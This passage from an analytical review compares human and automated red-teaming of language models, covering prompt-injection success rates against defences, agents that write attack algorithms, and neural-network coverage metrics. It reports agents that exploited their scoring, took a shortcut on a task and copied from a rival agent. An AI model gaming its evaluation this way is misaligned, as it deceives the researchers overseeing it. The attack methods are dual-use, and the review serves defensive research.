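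The table shows how often prompt injections succeeded in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a language model handles messages, bookings and files. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
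| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (filters the input) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the model) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who relied on it could have added any of these defences, measured 0% and concluded that the defence worked. (Nasr and colleagues say that the prompting defences made models no more robust, but Spotlighting does seem to have helped GPT-5 Mini.)

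Knowing the defence also helps an attacker. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of how MELON works.

Nasr and colleagues recruited human attackers through an online competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote texts to plant in the AgentDojo environment and could watch the model's reasoning and actions as it responded. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. A successful text earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read), so participants had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked.

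The competition and the search overlapped in 29 scenarios, each combining a model, a defence and a task. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and every scenario had at least one successful participant.

This comparison is unequal, as Nasr and colleagues explain in an appendix. A scenario counts as a success for the humans if any one of them beats it, and up to several hundred people tried each scenario. Suppose 300 people each have only a 2% chance of beating a scenario. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8%, even though most of them fail.

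The search had only one run per scenario. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, five runs per scenario would have a 92% chance of beating all 29. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some scenarios are harder than others and the search might fail on those every time. But Nasr and colleagues report that results varied a lot from run to run, and they expect repeated runs to help significantly.

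They also compared the search with individual participants, only three of whom attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of the three succeeded in 75%, compared with 69% for the search, and the other two did worse than the search. That six-point lead is only about two scenarios, and participants didn't put the same effort into each one. This is weak evidence that a very skilled person beats the search, and it suggests that an ordinary competitor doesn't.

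Query counts also don't settle whether human or automated attackers are better. Nasr and colleagues say that people collectively needed fewer queries than the automated search, and that the best participant used as few as 50. But if 300 people make 50 queries each, the total is 15,000. Each query also takes a person much longer than it takes a program.

The success rates per submission are even harder to interpret, because they probably depend on who submitted and how often. One person can raise the rate by resubmitting shorter versions of a working attack, or lower it by repeatedly sending hopeless attempts. For one Gemini model, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, which makes MELON look like a strong defence. For another, 28.8% succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it, but that increase is more likely due to submission patterns than to Spotlighting making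 the model easier to attack.

The comparison can't show that people are more efficient than the automated search, but it still shows that in nine of the 29 scenarios, at least one person found a successful attack when the search, as run, did not. A developer who had tested only with the search would have believed that those nine scenarios were safe.

### The Crucible puzzles

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, reached a rather different conclusion six months earlier. They analysed 400 days of records from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking language models. In most of its challenges, the user has to get a model to reveal hidden text. The records cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users could type into a chat window or write a program to send requests.

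Mulla and colleagues count a success when a user solves a challenge, however many attempts it takes. Only about 2% of attempts succeeded, but users solved 49% of the challenges they tried.

| How the user worked on a challenge | User-challenge pairs | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Partly by hand, partly with a program | 187 | 63.1% |
| With a program only | 160 | 76.9% |

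The users chose for themselves whether to write an attack program. Those who did probably knew more about language models than the average visitor and were more determined. Either difference would raise their solve rate even if the programs didn't help.

Users who automated their attacks don't seem to have done better by choosing easier challenges. Weighting each challenge's manual solve rate by the approximate number of users who automated it gives about 48%, almost exactly the overall manual rate. So the challenges they automated were, on average, about as hard for manual users as the rest. A more serious concern is that these users may have been more skilled or persistent than manual users.

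Persistence also affects the comparison because of how Mulla and colleagues labelled the sessions. Crucible users weren't asked whether they were running a program, so the researchers had to infer it. They first labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual, and those with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, as automated. A statistical classifier and two language models helped label the less obvious ones. Anyone who gave up after five tries therefore counted as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so the study is partly comparing people who kept going with people who stopped early.

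The two language models also disagreed about which sessions were automated. Claude 3.7 flagged 580 and GPT-4o flagged 881. Mulla and colleagues say they counted a session as automated if either model flagged it, which should give at least 881, but their final count is 868. They acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

The mixed group would look worse in the table than the purely automated group even if mixing manual and automated work were just as effective. Someone whose first program solves the challenge has no reason to try anything by hand. If the program fails, they may well do so, and they then join the mixed group with a challenge that has already proved difficult.

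The table lists five challenges where manual users did better, followed by four where automation did better. The automated column combines pure and mixed automation, and the last column's numbers are estimates from rounded percentages.

| Challenge | Manual success | Automated success | Users who automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| extractor | 33% | 27% | about 15 |
| whatistheflag3 | 51% | 50% | about 14 |
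| squeeze2 | 57% | 50% | about 6 |
| librarian | 41% | 25% | about 4 |
| squeeze3 | 9% | 0% | about 2 |
| bear4 | 84% | 95% | about 39 |
| puppeteer3 | 52% | 72% | about 32 |
| deeptweak | 0% | 56% | about 16 |
| popcorn | 0% | 50% | about 22 |

None of the five reversals is strong evidence. On librarian, one of about four users who automated succeeded. If their true chance of success had been 41%, the same as for manual users, one or none of the four would have succeeded about 46% of the time. Small samples also weaken some of the results in favour of automation. Librarian and popcorn are similar challenges, in which the user reaches a database through a language model. Automation did better than manual attacks on popcorn and worse on librarian, but only about four people attempted popcorn purely by hand.

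Deeptweak provides stronger evidence that automation helps. Nine of the roughly 16 users who automated solved it, while none of the roughly 17 others did. If automation made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about three times in 10,000. Even here, the users who automated may simply have been more persistent.

Mulla and colleagues suggest that manual work suits puzzles that need creative reasoning, while automation suits systematic exploration. That may be true, but their groups of two to fifteen people are too small to establish it. Their speed figures don't help much. They say that successful manual users were typically 5.2 times faster, but the medians they give, 1.5 and 11.6 minutes, differ by a factor of 7.7. The comparison may also be skewed, because people are unlikely to write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes.

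The researchers behind the Crucible study work for Dreadnode, the security company that built Crucible, which might benefit from a finding that automated testing works better. The other study has a similar issue in the opposite direction, because the two researchers who organised its human attacks came from HackAPrompt, which is known for competitions in which people attack language models. These affiliations don't make the numbers wrong, but they might have influenced which numbers went into the abstracts.

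### Counting both studies the same way

Much of the apparent contradiction between the headline results comes from their different units. Nasr and colleagues measure whether anyone in a crowd beat a scenario, while Mulla and colleagues measure how often one user solved one challenge.

The Crucible records allow a count by the first method. Users who worked only by hand solved 28 of the 30 challenges at least once, all except deeptweak and popcorn. Users who automated solved 29, all except squeeze3. Counted this way, the gap between manual and automated users shrinks from about 22 percentage points to one challenge. There were far more manual users, which helps them in this kind of count, just as it helped the participants in the competition.

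The gap in the competition also narrows when people are counted individually. The crowd beat the search by 31 points, but the best of three people beat it by about six, and the other two scored below it.

The targets also differed. Most of the Crucible challenges used older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and their designers presumably meant them to be solvable. The competition included newer models such as GPT-5, with defences that researchers had published as serious protection.

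Together, the studies suggest that a large group of motivated people can find a way past almost any of these targets, including some that a single run of a good search program doesn't beat. They also suggest that individuals who use a program are more likely to succeed than those who don't, at least when people choose for themselves whether to use one. Neither study gave people and programs equal time, money or numbers of attempts, so the results don't show which would find more failures for the same budget.

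The two studies also don't quite compare people with machines, because experts had a part in the automated attacks in both, much as they did with image classifiers. Every automated attack on Crucible came from a person who had decided to write a program. In the other study, researchers edited the search algorithm's instructions, chose its scoring method and checked the successful attacks by hand. The checking was necessary because, in one case, the reinforcement-learning attacker found a way to get high scores that revealed nothing about the defence.

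### Whether AI agents can design the attacks

An AI agent is a language model that can run programs and use the results to choose its next step. If an agent could read a defence, identify why the standard attack fails and write a better attack, it would be doing work that used to require an expert.

Carlini and colleagues tested AI agents against 75 defences for image classifiers. For 51 of these, they used code that researchers had published with their papers or that others had written from the papers. The other 24 came from a self-study course, with the code rewritten to be easy to understand. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images within a set limit. It succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

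An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the course exercises, breaking 18 of the 24 (75%), but it broke only 6 of the 51 real defences (a figure caption gives 9). An agent using the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the real defences (21%) and 13 of the exercises. Agents built for general programming broke none.

Carlini and colleagues divided the job into the four steps a human expert would follow, so they supplied some of the expertise themselves. The table shows how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet got against the real defences.

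| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Get the defended classifier to run in a suitable form | 31 |
| Make it possible to compute a gradient | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack that works | 13 |
| Carry out a full attack in many steps | 11 |

The agent failed on 20 defences before it had attacked anything. One obstacle was old software, as none of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow. This was an ordinary programming failure that a patient engineer could have fixed. The agent failed on another 18 defences at the second and third steps, where it had to find a useful gradient, a task much closer to what the experts of 2018 were good at. When the gradient existed but misled the attack, the agent never found the right remedy.

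These agents date from early 2025, so their scores are probably a poor guide to how well current agents perform. They already cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, far less than an expert would charge.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, tried to measure the value of machine-proposed attacks more directly, this time on language models. One agent reads recent research papers and writes code for the attacks it finds, along with some new combinations. Another agent chooses which of these attacks to use in each test. The tests were 240 requests that a model should refuse, and the main target was Llama 3.1 70B.

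| Attacks in the library | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human-designed and machine-proposed | 82% |
| Machine-proposed only | 78% |
| Human-designed only | 75% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the first figure is 86%.) The machine-proposed set's lead of three percentage points comes to about seven requests out of 240, which chance could easily produce. That set also offered eight attacks to choose from, while the human-designed set offered only four. Several of the eight were new implementations of methods that people had already published, and one of the four human-designed attacks is a program that uses a language model. Zhou and colleagues also tested each new attack on some of the same benchmark's requests before adding it to the library, which might have favoured the machine-proposed set. The experiment shows that an agent can turn published research into working attacks, but not that its own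 ideas are as good as an expert's.

Another result in the paper is more favorable to human attackers. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single fixed text by a human expert succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 0% to 5% for four earlier automated methods. AutoRedTeamer reached 28%, but its library included the expert's text.

By March 2026, agents were doing much more of the design work. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents, mostly running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote new white-box attack algorithms against language models. An agent started with 33 published methods and their results. It repeatedly wrote a new algorithm, tested it with a fixed amount of computing, and used the result to decide what to try next.

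The first target was a model OpenAI had built to screen messages for harmful content. The best published method got past it on 47.5% of 40 test requests, while the best algorithms from two separate agent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%. In a second experiment, the agents developed algorithms on three unrelated models, using a task unrelated to real attacks. The best of these then succeeded in all 50 tests against a version of Meta SecAlign, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken. The best published method succeeded in 82%, even after a program had tuned its settings.

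The agent wrote the search and a computer ran it, which is the same kind of work that experts did on image classifiers. But the agents depended heavily on earlier human work. Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning published methods, and *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 started with just one of those methods and internet access. Its best error score was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library (lower is better).

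People also still had to help judge what counted as a real success, which is another instance of the test oracle problem. Late in one run, the agent stopped improving its algorithm and began to exploit the scoring, for instance by trying one random starting point after another. The scores improved, but the attacks did no better on new targets. An agent running GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that solved the practice task without producing a better attack, and the researchers told it to stop. They had to halt and rewind another run because the agent had started copying from a rival agent on the same computers.

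Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, gave agents a task closer to Jin and Chen's idea of expert testing. Their system attacks coding assistants to cause failures and explain them. Before each attack, one agent must state why it expects the attack to work, under what condition, and what evidence would disprove the explanation. Another agent then designs the attack, and a third compares the outcome with the prediction. An explanation enters the final collection only if it has been confirmed at least three times and has a sufficiently good overall record.

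Like the description of a weak region, these explanations let a tester predict new failures. Mao and colleagues checked this by using them on tasks the system hadn't seen, with one attempt per task and no feedback. The attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks, three language models and two coding assistants. The best of five earlier automated methods reached 32.8%.

The real margin is somewhat smaller, because replaying the attacks published with the benchmarks succeeds about 37.0% of the time on average, more often than any of the five earlier methods. On one benchmark, DTap, the published attacks did slightly better than the new system with both assistants.

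In a side experiment, Mao and colleagues removed the agent that periodically criticises the collected explanations. The success rate during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but the rate on unseen tasks fell by almost 18 percentage points. The critic would have seemed useless from the first rate alone. This supports Jin and Chen's complaint that a summary statistic such as a single success rate can hide an effect like this. In this system, however, another language model supplied the critical reading that they expected from a human expert.

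The explanations also helped with repairs. When Mao and colleagues blocked the conditions the explanations named, the attack success rate on one benchmark fell by 41 points, about 14 points more than with the best general-purpose defence.

Developers of defences have begun to use agents and language models as adaptive attackers. In *APEX* (2026), GPT-5.4 uses feedback from earlier attempts against each defence to prepare a separate attack for it. *RATION* (2026) describes a similar test and compares it with a fixed attack, labelled "Manual", that takes the defence into account. The manual attack did worse than DTap's published attacks, which a program had produced without knowledge of the defence. The suggested reason is that the program had already improved them over many rounds against another agent. Knowing the defence may help less than a few hundred rounds of trial and error, at least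 when the person gets only one try.

*Claudini* and the paper by Mao and colleagues compare their agents with earlier algorithms and published attacks, not with people attacking the same targets. A more direct comparison would test these agents on the nine scenarios that only people beat in the 2025 competition.

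## What test coverage measures and whether it predicts failures

An attack success rate measures the share of attacks that worked, but not how much of the model they exercised. Ten thousand failed attacks are less reassuring if they all exercised the same small part of the model. Software engineers use test coverage to measure how thoroughly tests exercise a program, and since 2017 researchers have tried to do the same for neural networks. If coverage also predicted failures, Jin and Chen's case for an expert would be weaker, because a developer could keep adding tests until coverage was high.

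### Coverage in ordinary software

Suppose an online shop waives its delivery charge on orders of £50 or more. If every test order costs £20, the tests never run the line of code that removes the charge, so they can't reveal a mistake in it. Line coverage is the share of lines that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes of yes-or-no decisions that they reach. A low figure is useful because it shows the developer that tests are missing, in this case one with a larger order.

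A high coverage figure is less informative than a low one, because tests can cover all the code and still miss an error. If a programmer writes "more than £50" instead of "£50 or more", tests with orders of £20 and £60 run every line, take both branches and pass, because only an order of exactly £50 reveals the error.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) explain in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* that testers who rely on coverage assume that inputs covering the same code either all fail or all pass. The £50 order violates this assumption, as do many real bugs, such as those that Vadayath and colleagues' fuzzers reached but did not trigger.

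Line coverage is useless for checking what a neural network has learned. The program that runs a network is a short loop that multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up, applies a simple function and passes the results to the next layer. A single photograph usually runs every line. A network that recognises frogs and an untrained one that guesses can run the same code and differ only in their weights, so both can reach 100% line coverage.

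A tester can cover every leaf of a decision tree without trying any attacks, although coverage looks more promising for trees because training creates their branches. A tree of depth 8 has at most 256 leaves. The training program makes these leaves by dividing the training pictures into groups, so each leaf normally contains some of them. A tester can therefore reach 100% leaf coverage with at most 256 ordinary pictures, one for each leaf.

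Trying one might not change the coverage figure either. In the earlier attack on a tree, altering one pixel sent a frog picture to a leaf labelled "truck". If the tester had already tested a truck picture that reached that leaf, the frog picture would add nothing to the coverage, even though the leaf's label is right for the truck and wrong for the frog.

### Counting neurons

For neural networks, the first substitute for line coverage was neuron coverage, which a testing system called DeepXplore introduced in 2017. A tester chooses a threshold t and counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds t for at least one test:

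neuron coverage = (neurons with an output above t for at least one test) / (all neurons)

An invented network has four neurons and a threshold of 0.5. It answers "frog" if neuron 1 has the highest output, "truck" if neuron 2 does, and "ship" if neuron 4 does.

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Answer | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.23 | frog | 50% |
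| Truck | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.12 | truck | 75% |
| Ship | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.94 | ship | 100% |
| Frog after an attack | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.25 | truck | 100% |

The first three pictures cover every neuron, and the network labels all of them correctly. The attacked frog, the only failure in the table, activates neurons 1 and 2. The frog and the truck had already covered those neurons, so coverage does not change. No earlier picture activated both at once, but neuron coverage does not measure combinations.

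The DeepGauge measures, introduced in 2018, track coverage in finer detail than earlier ones. Most of them start by recording the lowest and highest output each neuron produces on the training data.

| Measure | What the tests have to cover |
|---|---|
| Section coverage (k-multisection neuron coverage) | Each of k equal sections of every neuron's training range |
| Boundary coverage (neuron boundary coverage) | The regions below and above every neuron's training range |
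| Upper-boundary coverage (strong neuron activation coverage) | Only the region above each range |
| Top-k coverage | Every neuron, which counts as covered once it is among the k most active in its layer |

Suppose all four neurons in the example had outputs between 0 and 1 in training, and the tester divides each range into ten sections, for a total of 40. The three ordinary pictures cover 12 sections, or 30%. The attacked frog picture covers three more, which raises section coverage to 37.5%.

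Section coverage rises when an input produces outputs in new sections, whether or not the network's answer is wrong. A second ordinary ship might therefore raise coverage even more. If its outputs are 0.04, 0.45, 0.16 and 0.85, it adds four new sections to the original 12, although the network labels it correctly.

### Measuring surprise, spread and diversity

Surprise adequacy, introduced in 2019, compares a network's activation trace for a test with its traces for the training data. An activation trace consists of the outputs of all the neurons in one chosen layer. One version estimates the density of training traces around the test's trace and counts the test as surprising if that density is low.

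Another version of surprise uses distances between traces. Suppose the network labels a test picture "frog". The program finds the training frog whose trace is closest to the test picture's, at a distance of 2. It then finds the training picture from any other class whose trace is closest to that frog's, at a distance of 4. The surprise is 2/4 = 0.5. It would be higher if the test picture were further from the training frogs, or if those frogs were closer to another class. To measure surprise coverage, testers divide the range of possible surprise values into sections, often 1,000, and calculate the share that the tests have reached.

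Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, object that all these measures chop continuous outputs into pieces and mostly ignore how neurons work together. Their alternative, NLC (for "neural coverage"), measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer spread. It uses the variance of each neuron's output, which is the average squared distance from its mean, and the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is large when the two rise and fall together. For a network whose layers each have some number m of neurons:

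NLC = sum over layers of (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, so the double sum includes both variances and covariances. NLC has no threshold or number of sections to set, and a program can update it with each new test without revisiting earlier ones.

All the measures so far except leaf coverage require access to the network's neurons. Aghababaeyan and colleagues wanted one that a tester could use on somebody else's model, so they measured the diversity of the pictures themselves. A separate network, VGG-16, converts each picture into a list of numbers describing its shapes and colours, called features. If V is the table with one row of features per picture, the geometric diversity of the set is

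G = det(V · Vᵀ)

G is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. With two pictures and two features, the shape is a parallelogram. Pictures with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) span an area of 1, so G is 1. If the second picture is instead (0.9, 0.1), nearly the same as the first, the area shrinks to 0.1 and G to 0.01. If any two pictures are identical, G is zero no matter how varied the rest of the set is, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues remove duplicates first. G is also zero when a set has more pictures than features.

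### How easily the figures rise

Some of these figures are high almost regardless of the tests. Yuan and colleagues measured the neuron coverage of BigGAN, an image-generating network, after training it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. At a threshold of 0.25, coverage was 99.97% with 32,000 inputs from all ten classes and 99.95% with 3,200 inputs from a single class. A developer who had tested only one class could hardly have told from the coverage figure that the other nine were missing.

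Raising the threshold to 0.75 separates the two sets somewhat better, at 86.66% and 76.90%. But the result then depends on a threshold that the tester has to choose with little guidance.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage is related to resistance to attack. They trained 25 image classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attacked each with three methods. They then retrained each network once per method, using its original data plus that method's successful attacks, which produced another 75 networks. For all 100, they computed eight kinds of coverage and two kinds of robustness measure. One of the robustness measures, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change to an image that could alter the network's answer.

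Networks with higher neuron coverage tended to be slightly less robust. The Kendall correlation between coverage and the CLEVER robustness score was between −0.16 and −0.29. For any two networks with different scores, the one with higher coverage was less robust about 58% to 65% of the time. The only positive correlation, between upper-boundary coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10, was weak.

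This first comparison tests coverage rather indirectly. Dong and colleagues ran the same standard test set on every network for a given dataset, so the differences in coverage came from the networks. A tester usually has one network and wants to know which of two test sets is better. High coverage in this comparison might only mean that a network uses many neurons for each picture.

Their second comparison is closer to how developers would use coverage. They measured how much the attacked pictures raised coverage and how much more robust the network became after training on those pictures. They found no correlation between the two for any coverage measure except top-k coverage, which correlated negatively with the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

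Dong and colleagues suggest an explanation that has little to do with coverage. A programmer can fix a bug in ordinary software by repairing the faulty line and leaving the rest alone, but retraining can change the whole network, with no guarantee that the new one is more robust. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that raising coverage leads to better networks, but a test set could still be good at finding failures that retraining doesn't fix.

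### Test sets of equal size

In earlier experiments, researchers measured the coverage of a set of ordinary pictures, added an equal number of adversarial ones and found that coverage rose. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, noted that this doubled the size of the set, so adding any pictures, adversarial or not, might have raised coverage.

They checked this on ResNet-20, a classifier for CIFAR-10. Section coverage was 58.53% with 5,000 ordinary pictures. Adding 5,000 attacked pictures raised it to 63.83%, and adding 5,000 other ordinary pictures instead raised it to 64.50%. As in the four-neuron example, the attacked pictures added slightly less coverage than the ordinary ones.

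In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the number of tests constant. They used nine pairs of dataset and network, including image classifiers, two networks that steer a car and one that recognises spoken words. For each network and attack method, they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs, each with a random share of attacked inputs, and checked whether sets with a larger share had higher coverage. Sets of 100 and 500 inputs gave similar results. The table counts the 29 combinations of network and attack.

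| Correlation with the share of attacked inputs | Section coverage | Upper-boundary coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or stronger, positive | 1 | 5 |
| Weak, positive | 6 | 9 |
| Not significant | 9 | 12 |
| Negative | 13 | 3 |

Section coverage was more often negatively than positively correlated with the share of attacked inputs in a test set. On one of the driving networks, the correlation was −0.99 both for pictures with part of the view blocked and for pictures with the lighting changed. A developer who picked the test set with the highest section coverage would almost always have picked one with few altered pictures.

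Upper-boundary coverage did best of the five measures that count neurons, but its results depended heavily on the attack. On ResNet-20, its correlation was 0.72 under the fast gradient sign method, 0.14 under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.06 under an attack that changes only the most influential pixels. Testing with the fast gradient sign method alone would have made the measure look much better than it is. Chen and colleagues explain that this method does not minimize its changes, so it pushes more neurons beyond their usual range.

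Surprise coverage was more promising. The density version had at least a moderate positive correlation for five of the nine networks, reaching 0.91 or more on MNIST. It worked poorly on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have many more classes. Networks misclassify more images in these datasets, and because the method compares each test image with training images of the predicted class, it compares misclassified images with the wrong class.

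The results also depend on the highest surprise value the tester counts. This limit is meant to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple in a test of traffic-sign recognition. Chen and colleagues first counted every input. When they lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth, the correlations fell from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08 on MNIST, and from between 0.54 and 0.71 to about −0.85 on ResNet-20.

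Chen and colleagues call this a relatively slight change, but it probably removed mostly attacked inputs, which tend to be the most surprising. That would explain why the correlations collapsed. This is also a practical problem for the tester, because a limit that removes the apple may remove the attacks too.

They also tried sets containing only ordinary inputs, and compared each set's coverage with the share of inputs the network got wrong. In 45 of 61 cases there was no significant correlation, and none of the correlations was even moderate. This is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems, because random sets of ordinary pictures hardly differ in how many errors they contain. The MNIST network was 98.68% accurate, so a set of 1,000 pictures would contain about 13 errors, typically give or take four. Ranking such similar sets would be hard even with a good measure.

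### Diversity and distinct faults

Counting wrong answers has another drawback, which is that many of them may come from the same weakness. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore tried to count distinct faults instead:

1. Collect all the pictures that a network gets wrong.
2. Describe each by its VGG-16 features, its correct label and the network's wrong label.
3. Group similar pictures with a clustering algorithm, and discard those that fit no group.
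4. Count each group as one fault.

This gave between 85 and 187 faults per network. To check whether the pictures in a group failed for the same reason, Aghababaeyan and colleagues took the ten largest groups for each of two CIFAR-10 networks. For each group, they added 85% of its pictures to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the rest. The original networks had got all of these pictures wrong. After retraining, the first network got an average of 67% of the remaining pictures in the group right, compared with 28% of the pictures in other groups. For the second network, the figures were 69% and 30%. The pictures within a group therefore seem to share causes, although the causes overlap between groups.

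They then drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 pictures, and compared the number of faults in each set with its diversity and coverage. On four small networks for CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the correlation between faults and geometric diversity ranged from 0.25 to 0.39. With 60 sets, a single correlation of at least 0.25 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 20. But the correlations were positive for all four networks at all five sizes, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

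The coverage measures were far less consistent. On one MNIST network, boundary coverage had a correlation of −0.30 for sets of 100 pictures and 0.32 for sets of 200. On the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation for top-k coverage was 0.36 for sets of 200 and almost zero for sets of 1,000.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that geometric diversity tracks the number of faults better than coverage does, and they conclude that it "far outperforms" coverage. But a correlation of 0.3 is still weak. Diversity would account for only about 9% of the variation in how the test sets rank by number of faults. The more diverse of two random sets would reveal slightly more faults on average, but it would often reveal fewer.

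The method may also favour diversity, because the diversity score and the grouping of errors both use VGG-16 features. A set that is spread out by those features is more likely to cover many error groups. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked a related possibility by grouping all the test pictures, including those the networks got right. Sets that covered more of these groups did not contain more faults, which makes the worry less serious, but a comparison that used different features for the two steps would be more convincing. In preliminary tests that counted wrong answers instead of error groups, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the count.

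Another limitation is that the networks were not very accurate. Their LeNet-5 network for MNIST had an accuracy of 87.85%, compared with 98.68% for the one Chen and colleagues tested. Diversity may help less when a network has only a few rare weaknesses. All the pictures were also unaltered, so the results are not evidence about attacks.

### The case for NLC

Yuan and colleagues accept that the earlier coverage measures are poor and argue that better ones are possible. Since nobody knows a test set's true coverage, they made test sets that they thought any good measure should rank in a certain order. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10, given as increases over the coverage that the training data had already achieved.

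| Test set | Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | Section coverage, k = 100 | Upper-boundary coverage | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary test pictures | 2.15% | 8.52% | 0% | 1.03 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 pictures | 2.52% | 26.96% | 0.97% | 0.05 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 pictures | 4.54% | 28.37% | 2.62% | 0.47 |
| Pictures altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.90% | 0% | 2.73% | 2.4 |
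| Pictures altered by projected gradient descent | 1.43% | 0% | 23.22% | 22.9 |

The first three rows test for diversity. Yuan and colleagues think that 10,000 different photographs should score higher than any number of noisy copies of 100 photographs, and only NLC ranks them that way here. NLC also ranked real inputs above copies on a network that classifies film reviews, where the copies were 100 reviews with their words shuffled. It was 1,280 for the real reviews, 133 for the larger set of shuffled reviews and 11 for the smaller set.

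The last two rows show whether each measure rises with failures. Yuan and colleagues argue that a set of successful attacks reveals more faults and more untested behaviour than a set of ordinary pictures, so it should score higher. NLC and upper-boundary coverage pass this test, but neuron coverage and section coverage fail.

The attacked sets came from the 50,000 training pictures, so they were much larger than the ordinary set, which is the problem Chen and colleagues had pointed out. But size doesn't explain the difference, because NLC still rose by 8.6 when Yuan and colleagues attacked the 10,000 test pictures with projected gradient descent instead, compared with 1.03 for the same pictures unaltered.

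Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the measures were detecting failures or only the faint patterns that an attack adds to a picture. They changed 1,000 test pictures using the same attacks, but kept the changes too weak to alter the network's answer. Upper-boundary coverage rose by 2.30% with Carlini and Wagner's changes, more than it had with all 10,000 ordinary pictures. NLC rose by only 0.13. They take this to show that upper-boundary coverage reacts to unusual patterns, while NLC reacts to faults.

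### The objections to NLC

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC is not really a coverage measure. Adding a test to a set should never lower its coverage, because the earlier tests still exercise everything they did before. But NLC is based on variance, which can fall when tests are added. For example, if two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100, and adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

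Yuan and colleagues had noticed this, so their program ignores any test that would lower the figure. Kim and colleagues point out that the same four tests can then give different results depending on their order. If +10 and −10 come first, the program records 100 and ignores the other two. If +5 and −5 come first, it records 25, and the other two raise this only to 62.5.

Kim and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times to see how much this matters in practice. The lowest NLC was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. Differences this large could mislead a developer checking whether a few new tests have helped, but they are far too small to reverse the comparisons in the table, where NLC differs between sets by a factor of two or more.

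NLC also has no maximum. A developer can aim for 90% branch coverage, but an NLC of 400 doesn't show whether testing is nearly finished or has barely begun. Yuan and colleagues suggest that testers can regard the network's behaviour as almost fully explored once the variance stops rising, but it might also stop because the tester has run out of ideas for new tests.

Two further objections concern how NLC combines covariances into one total. In every network that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed over 89% of the total, so NLC mostly reflects that layer when it should reflect all of them. Adding up covariances also loses information about which neurons vary together. Suppose three neurons each have a variance of 4. In one case, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, as do neurons 2 and 3. In another, neurons 1 and 3 have a covariance of 2 and neuron 2 is independent.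 The double sum, which counts each covariance twice, is 16 in both cases.

Kim and colleagues propose using the determinant, which is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second. It measures the same kind of volume as geometric diversity, but uses the network's neurons instead of features of the pictures. They admit that it takes more computation and would not solve the problems of order and the missing maximum.

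### Whether coverage should rise on adversarial inputs

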